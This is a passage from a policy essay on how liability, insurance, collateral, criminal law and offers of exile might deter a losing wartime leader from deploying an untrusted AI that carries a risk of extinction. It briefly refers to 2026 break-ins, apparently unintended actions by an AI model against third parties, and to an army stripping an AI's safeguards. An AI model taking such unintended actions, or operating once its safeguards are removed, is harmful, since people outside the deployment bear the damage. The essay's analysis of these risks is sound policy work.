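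Many national laws punish people for recklessly endangering others, even if nobody gets hurt, and an international crime of this type has been proposed. In 2021 an expert panel defined *ecocide* as unlawful or wanton acts committed knowing that severe environmental damage is substantially likely. Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa proposed adding it to the Rome Statute in 2024. A similar crime for dangerous AI would fit the leader's gamble far better than any existing one, though lawyers would argue about whether 10% is "substantially likely".

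### Why the threat of trial may not work

Even if deploying the AI were a crime, the threat of punishment might not deter the leader much. The leader is unlikely to face trial after winning, and nobody could hold one after extinction, so the threat matters mainly in the 50% of cases that end in ordinary defeat. Suppose, as before, that staying in power scores 1 and both ruin and extinction score 0, and that a conviction lowers the score for ruin by c. Deploying the AI then scores 0.4 − 0.5c on average and holding back scores 0.1, so the leader holds back only if c exceeds 0.6.

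This means the punishment must add a further loss of more than 60% of the difference between power and ruin. If the chance of conviction after defeat is only one in four, that loss must be more than 2.4 times the difference. The ICC's maximum sentence is life imprisonment, so the further loss is close to zero for a leader who already expects to be shot or to die in prison.

A court could make the gamble more tempting. A leader who values life after defeat at 0.8 holds back, because that is above the 0.75 threshold. If prosecutors then promise to try that leader for earlier crimes, life after defeat may be worth only 0.5. Holding back is then worth 0.55 and deploying the AI 0.65, so the leader deploys it. The threat of prosecution can deter the gamble only if the punishment depends on whether the leader uses the AI.

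The political scientists Hyeran Jo and Beth Simmons concluded in 2016 that the ICC can deter some governments, as well as rebel groups that want to be seen as legitimate. Those governments usually had something left to protect. A leader who still holds power can be very hard to arrest. ICC judges issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir of Sudan in 2009, but he stayed in office until his army removed him in 2019. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the court.

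The threat of prison may work better on the officers and engineers who have to carry out the order than on the leader who gives it. Many of them could expect to survive a defeat and go home, so they would have a lot to lose. Under article 33 of the Rome Statute, obeying orders is no defence if the order was manifestly unlawful. But prosecutors could use that rule only if carrying out the order was a crime, and recklessly deploying an untrusted AI is not clearly one yet.

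## Liability, insurance and safe exile as ways to change the leader's choice

Prison is one way to make a leader bear some of the harm from the gamble, but economists more often recommend financial charges. In 1920 the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing harmful activities by the amount of harm they do to others. If a tonne of coal causes £5 of smoke damage, the factory owner pays £5 a tonne and burns less coal. Courts can achieve much the same by making the owner compensate the neighbours. Either method works only if the owner can pay and somebody is there to collect.

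### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call people *judgment proof* if they cannot pay what a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how such people behave. Someone with assets of 10 who might cause a loss of 100 can lose only 10, so they treat the loss as if it were 10. If the chance of an accident is 10%, they expect to pay 1, although the average harm is 10, so they will go ahead for any gain above 1.

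They will also take too little care. Suppose a precaution costs 3 and is worth taking because it halves the risk, preventing 5 of harm on average. Under *strict liability*, where people pay for any harm they cause however careful they were, the precaution saves an owner money only if they have assets above 60. Under a *negligence* rule, careful people pay nothing, so the precaution removes the owner's whole bill and saves them money if they have assets above 30. Shavell proves that, in general, negligence gives people with few assets a stronger incentive to be careful than strict liability does. But someone with assets of 10 ignores the precaution under both rules.

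A leader facing ruin will probably lose everything they own to the enemy or the next government, so a court order would add almost nothing to the loss, and after extinction there would be no court to issue one. A remedy therefore has to impose a loss on the leader before the harm happens, or work through somebody else.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed a way to charge AI companies for disasters that no court could deal with afterwards. He would start with strict liability, which many courts already apply to unusually dangerous activities. *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger: if it bites off your hand, the neighbour has to pay even if they took reasonable precautions. Under ordinary negligence law, a victim of an AI system would have to identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed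 to take, and American courts do not count the decision not to build the system as a precaution. Strict liability therefore does more to discourage companies from deploying a dangerous system at all, although Shavell's result favours negligence for encouraging care.

Strict liability still leaves out harms too large for anyone to pay. In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil suggests charging for them through punitive damages when smaller accidents happen. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of causing an accident that costs $10 million, and a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The disaster adds $100 million to the expected harm. To make the company account for that sum in advance, a court would charge it $2 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened, since 5% of $2 billion is $100 million.

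The method works badly if near misses are rare. If the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion, and many companies would again be unable to pay. Weil concedes that liability is unlikely to deter enough if decision-makers expect few warnings. He also thinks companies might prevent the small accidents without making the disaster less likely, so he would award these damages only to the extent that precautions against the small accident would also reduce the larger risk.

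American courts could extend strict liability to AI without new legislation, but they would find the punitive damages Weil proposes much harder to adopt. They normally reserve such damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil therefore thinks legislation is the more likely route for these damages. Large awards might also increase the fear of lawsuits, which Ramakrishnan warns can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Anthropic published its own account of the 2026 break-ins, but a company facing billions of dollars in damages might not have done so.

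Weil would also require AI companies to buy insurance. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), he proposed requiring more cover as a model's dangerous capabilities grow. Because an insurer has its own money at stake, it can refuse to cover a reckless company. But Shavell found that compulsory insurance encourages care only if the insurer can observe how careful the customer is. Otherwise, a fully insured customer has no financial reason to take care. An insurer would struggle to judge an untrusted AI that even its developers cannot verify. Ordinary insurance also does nothing to discourage risking extinction, because an insurer that would never have to pay for it can sell the cover for almost nothing.

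Even the best version of this scheme binds companies much more than governments. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the US government for some injuries, but it rules out punitive damages and excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in foreign countries. Foreign courts offer little more. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts could not hear claims against Germany for its army's crimes in the Second World War. A lawsuit would also take years, which is too late to influence a leader who expects to fall within weeks.

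### Collateral and its impossible size

In Tan's model, racing states ignore the size of a catastrophe because they expect to share it. Tan would make each state or company put collateral in an account controlled by an independent custodian before anything goes wrong. It would forfeit the money if it deployed an AI without an independent safety certificate, whether or not the AI caused harm, so the penalty would not require a court to survive a catastrophe.

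Tan calculates that the collateral should be 2D, where D is the loss each of the two states would suffer in a catastrophe. If D is 100, the collateral is 200. In the earlier example, where deployment costs 10 and the system is safe with probability 0.8, that collateral raises the prize needed for deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, the level a planner for both states would choose.

Tan's rule doesn't match the formula behind this result. In the formula, the state loses its collateral only if the AI turns out to be unsafe, which has a 20% chance here, but under the rule, a state that deploys without a certificate always loses it. A certain loss of 40 deters as much as a 20% chance of losing 200, so collateral of 40 would be enough.

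The scheme is still unaffordable after the correction. Even if forfeiture were certain, a 10% risk would require collateral of about 12 years of world output, as much as it would cost to compensate everyone in advance. Tan admits that no company or government could post a deposit of 2D when D is the cost of global ruin. He argues that smaller deposits would still help, because any forfeiture makes deployment less attractive, and that the scheme suits severe accidents that people survive.

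A company that wants to stay in business has good reason to protect its deposit. A government at peace might agree by treaty to post one if its rivals did the same. But a losing leader risks only public money that the enemy may soon control anyway. In the running example, forfeiture hurts the leader only after a victory, and holding back becomes the better choice only if forfeiture would destroy more than three-quarters of the value of staying in power. Tan accepts that a state might rationally give up its deposit to avoid losing its power to decide its own future.

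### Paying people before they are exposed

Under a proposal called "apocalypse insurance," a developer that wanted to endanger everyone would have to pay each person directly, rather than through courts or custodians. It would pay in advance, while people could still spend the money. The payment would be closer to buying permission than to insurance, and a more reckless developer would pay more.

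The price would rise with the risk. If a 10% chance of extinction costs 12 years of world output, a one-in-a-million chance costs about $14 billion, which a large AI company could pay. A 1% chance would cost more than a year of world output. The scheme's main attraction is that it would therefore allow only very small risks. But somebody would have to estimate the risk, and the developer would want a low estimate. Governments would also have to decide what to do about people who refused the money, and who should collect on behalf of people not yet born. Even the proposal's supporters doubt that any existing institution could run it.

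A losing government could only promise outsiders a share of the gains from victory, and they would receive nothing if it lost.

| Remedy | Company | Government at peace | Government losing a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages for near misses | Strong if near misses are common | Weak, because governments limit lawsuits against themselves | Almost none |
| Collateral | Useful for harms people survive | Possible if rivals agree to it | Weak, because the money may be lost anyway |
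| Payment in advance | Affordable only for tiny risks | Affordable only for tiny risks | Unaffordable |

### What current bills would do

Legislators have recently taken more interest in third parties, people harmed by AI systems who never dealt with the developer. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on October 7, 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted a CLAIM Act to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that a Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care but override state AI laws.

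The most ambitious of these proposals is the SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican are preparing in the House of Representatives. They released an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) listed civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, but did not mention compensation for third parties. The discussion draft that followed went further by making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The 2026 break-ins fit that description well. The government would get its emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any of these bills.

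The Future of Life Institute (2026) also wants states to make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Under its model bill, victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, and they could sue for six years after discovering their injury. The bill would void any contract that made somebody else cover the developer's liability. The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for a replacement.

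These proposals aim mainly at companies, and an army could get around them. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a military contractor from a lawsuit over a helicopter's design, reasoning that contractors who follow precise government specifications should share some of the government's immunity. An AI company that built a weapon to order would probably claim the same protection. A 1958 law also lets the US government promise to cover its contractors' losses from unusually hazardous work. Even if a state had voided private contracts to cover such losses, it probably could not cancel a federal promise.

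Removing safeguards might also help the company escape liability. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer of its AI unless someone else makes a substantial change that was unforeseeable. If an army removed the safeguards, the developer could say that the army had turned the AI into a different product. Victims would then have to argue that anyone selling AI to an army should expect such changes.

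### People who still have something to lose

One of Shavell's remedies suits the losing leader better: the law can extend liability to people who have assets and some control over whoever might cause the harm. For example, an employer pays for accidents that employees cause at work, and so has a reason to train them. A leader's gamble likewise depends on many people who are not facing ruin.

The company that supplies the AI is the most obvious target for liability, because it has shareholders and customers in other countries and expects to exist after the war. A data centre operator is in a similar position, especially if its servers are in a neutral country. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would let victims recover damages from developers, distributors and deployers together, with each party's share depending on its contribution to the harm. If suppliers expected to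 pay, they might refuse to deliver an unverified system or insist on keeping the power to switch it off.

Companies also respond to liability by moving it elsewhere. After the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990 effectively removed the limits on shippers' liability for oil spills, shippers and oil owners looked for ways to reduce their exposure, and at least one international oil company reportedly began shifting legal ownership of some of its oil. An AI supplier could sell through a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests that courts should then hold the parent company liable, and legislators could write that into an AI law. They could also require a minimum level of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, criticises such requirements because they can exclude people whose activities would be worthwhile. That objection is weaker for AI systems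 that could kill everyone, since nobody has enough assets to cover the harm.

Once the army has its own copy of the AI and its own computers, supplier liability has little effect, and the people who run the system matter most. Suppose an officer values life after an ordinary defeat at 0.9 of life after a victory, because officers of that rank can expect to go home. On that scale, holding back is worth 0.91 and deploying the AI only 0.85, so the officer has a selfish reason to refuse the order even without a threat of prosecution.

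But the officer's reason to refuse is weak. Even if refusing would certainly stop the deployment, it would not be worth it for the officer if the chance of being shot were more than about 7%. If another officer would carry out the order instead, refusing would put the first officer in danger without preventing the deployment. Neutral governments and the enemy could make refusing more attractive by promising asylum to anyone who refuses, publicly enough that officers know their colleagues have heard the promise too. The enemy could also promise lenient treatment after the war. Threatening all officers with prison could backfire, as it can with the leader.

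Allies have more power than any single officer. Khrushchev could refuse Castro because the missiles were Soviet. Similarly, an ally that supplies chips, data centre space or ammunition could make its help conditional on the leader not using an untrusted AI. This works best when the ally can survive the leader's defeat. An ally that expects to fall next may want the gamble as much as the leader does.

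### Coase and paying the leader to stop

All these remedies try to make somebody pay for creating the risk. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase pointed out that the victims can also pay to stop the harm. In an English case he discussed, from 1879, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Suppose the machinery is worth £100 a year to the confectioner and the noise costs the doctor £300. If the law protects the doctor, the confectioner has to stop. If it protects the confectioner, the doctor can pay him £200 to stop, which leaves both better off. The law determines who pays, but the noise ends either way, as long as the neighbours can bargain without much trouble or expense and trust each other to keep the agreement.

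Rewarding a leader for not doing harm may be the only bargain available when no court can reach them, though most people dislike the idea. A losing leader usually wants safety most, and other countries can offer it through exile.

In the running example, deploying the AI is worth 0.4 to a leader who scores ruin and extinction at 0. If safe exile is worth more than 0.4 of survival in power, the leader would therefore give up the AI and leave, even without caring about anyone else. The agreement reduces expected deaths among the other 8 billion people by 800 million. If each of them paid $1, they would raise $8 billion, far more than most exiles need to live comfortably.

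The terms of the offer matter a great deal:

| Offer | Exile must be worth more than |
|---|---|
| The leader goes now, and the offer ends if they use the AI | 0.40 |
| The leader fights on without the AI and can go into exile after a defeat | 0.33 |
| The leader can go now or after using the AI and losing | 0.80 |

The offer in the middle row can be the least generous because the leader keeps the 10% chance of surviving in power. It also lets the war continue, so the enemy might not like it. The last offer has to be the most generous because it makes the gamble safer for the leader, who can try the AI first and leave if it fails. Anyone offering exile should therefore make clear that using the AI ends the offer.

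Leaders in trouble have accepted exile before. Kaiser Wilhelm II fled to the neutral Netherlands in November 1918 as Germany was losing the First World War. The Dutch refused to hand him over to the Allies, and he died there in 1941. In 1994, with American troops already in Haiti, the United States flew the country's military ruler, Raoul Cédras, to Panama and agreed to rent houses he owned in Haiti. Neither man had a weapon that could end humanity, but both cases show that governments will sometimes accept unpleasant terms to get a leader out.

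### Whether the leader can trust the offer

Charles Taylor, the president of Liberia, resigned in August 2003 and moved to Nigeria, which had offered him asylum. A UN-backed court had already charged him with war crimes in Sierra Leone. Nigeria handed him over in 2006, and he is serving a 50-year sentence. A leader who remembers Taylor will discount any promise of safety. If secure exile is worth 0.6 and a broken promise means ruin, the leader should accept only if the promise is more than two-thirds likely to be kept.

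The political scientist Daniel Krcmaric studied how international prosecution changed leaders' willingness to go into exile. He takes 1998 as the turning point because that year governments adopted the Rome Statute and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former dictator. Before then, leaders responsible for mass atrocities were about as likely as other leaders to go into exile. Since then, they have been about six times less likely than other leaders to do so. Krcmaric also finds that such leaders now fight longer civil wars because exile is no longer a good option.

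This is the best evidence that a credible offer of exile can affect a leader's decision, though it comes from comparing leaders rather than from an experiment. Few leaders fall in any year, and other things changed around the same time. For example, the Cold War had already ended, so the great powers had less reason to shelter old clients. Safe exile is also still possible, as Russia showed when it took in Bashar al-Assad of Syria in December 2024 despite his government's atrocities.

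Assad's case suggests that the best guarantee of safe exile comes from a powerful host country that is not a member of the International Criminal Court. The UN Security Council can also suspend the Court's cases, but it would have to renew the suspension every 12 months. Hosts may be slightly reluctant to hand over an exile because doing so would make their later promises less valuable.

The other side needs a guarantee too. If the leader leaves but the AI stays behind, the next leader may face the same defeat and make the same gamble. The agreement would have to cover the generals who could take over, and inspectors would have to remove or disable the system. They could check known data centres but might miss a hidden copy, which would fit on a few disks. The leader would not want to give up the AI before reaching safety, since it is the reason anyone is offering exile. A neutral country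 could hold the last working copy until the leader had arrived.

### Who pays, and who else would want to be paid

Everyone gains from the leader's departure whether or not they helped arrange it, so each country would prefer another to pay. Economists call this *free riding*, and it often prevents the bargaining Coase described when there are many victims. It may be a smaller problem here because the agreement costs little compared with the danger. A country of 300 million people faces 30 million expected deaths and would gain even if it paid the whole $8 billion. The enemy has an even stronger motive to pay, since the leader's departure also helps it win the war.

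Finding a host country may be harder than finding the money. The host has to live, possibly for decades, with an exile whom its own voters and the exile's victims may detest. Other countries could share that burden by paying the host or giving it something else it wants.

Extortion is a more serious objection. Suppose a losing leader with an untrusted AI is offered an exile worth 0.6, while one without an AI has only a 10% chance of surviving in power, worth 0.1. Any leader who fears losing a war then has a strong reason to acquire such a system. A leader who would never use it could also pretend to be desperate. If exile stops one gamble that carries a 10% risk of extinction but leads ten other leaders to acquire systems that each carry a 1% risk, the total risk stays about the same.

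One solution is to offer safe exile to every losing leader, whether or not they have an AI. Having an AI then earns a leader no extra reward, and a leader who has one still prefers exile, worth 0.6, to the gamble, worth 0.4. The offer would also shorten some ordinary wars.

But every version of the exile offer has a drawback. Offering exile to every losing leader would weaken the threat of justice, which helps prevent atrocities. Krcmaric found that, as exile has been closed off, leaders who want to keep that option have become less likely to commit them. Limiting the offer to leaders with a dangerous AI would preserve the threat for everyone else, but it would again reward owning one. Excluding leaders who have committed atrocities would leave out many of those with the most to fear from defeat.

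The victims of the leader's earlier crimes have the strongest complaint. They would see the leader escape trial, perhaps with public money, by threatening to kill everyone else. If a comfortable exile is worth 0.7, the host can partly answer them by confiscating the leader's fortune, forbidding any return to politics and restricting the leader's movements, as long as what remains is worth more than the threshold of 0.4 after allowing for the chance of betrayal. The confiscated money could go to the victims, and a public inquiry could record what happened to them.

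Once a desperate leader has the AI, it is hard to defend refusing such an agreement for the sake of a trial, because the leader's victims and their children are among the people the AI might kill. Whether governments should promise exile in advance is much less certain, because it depends on how many future leaders the promise would tempt, which nobody knows.
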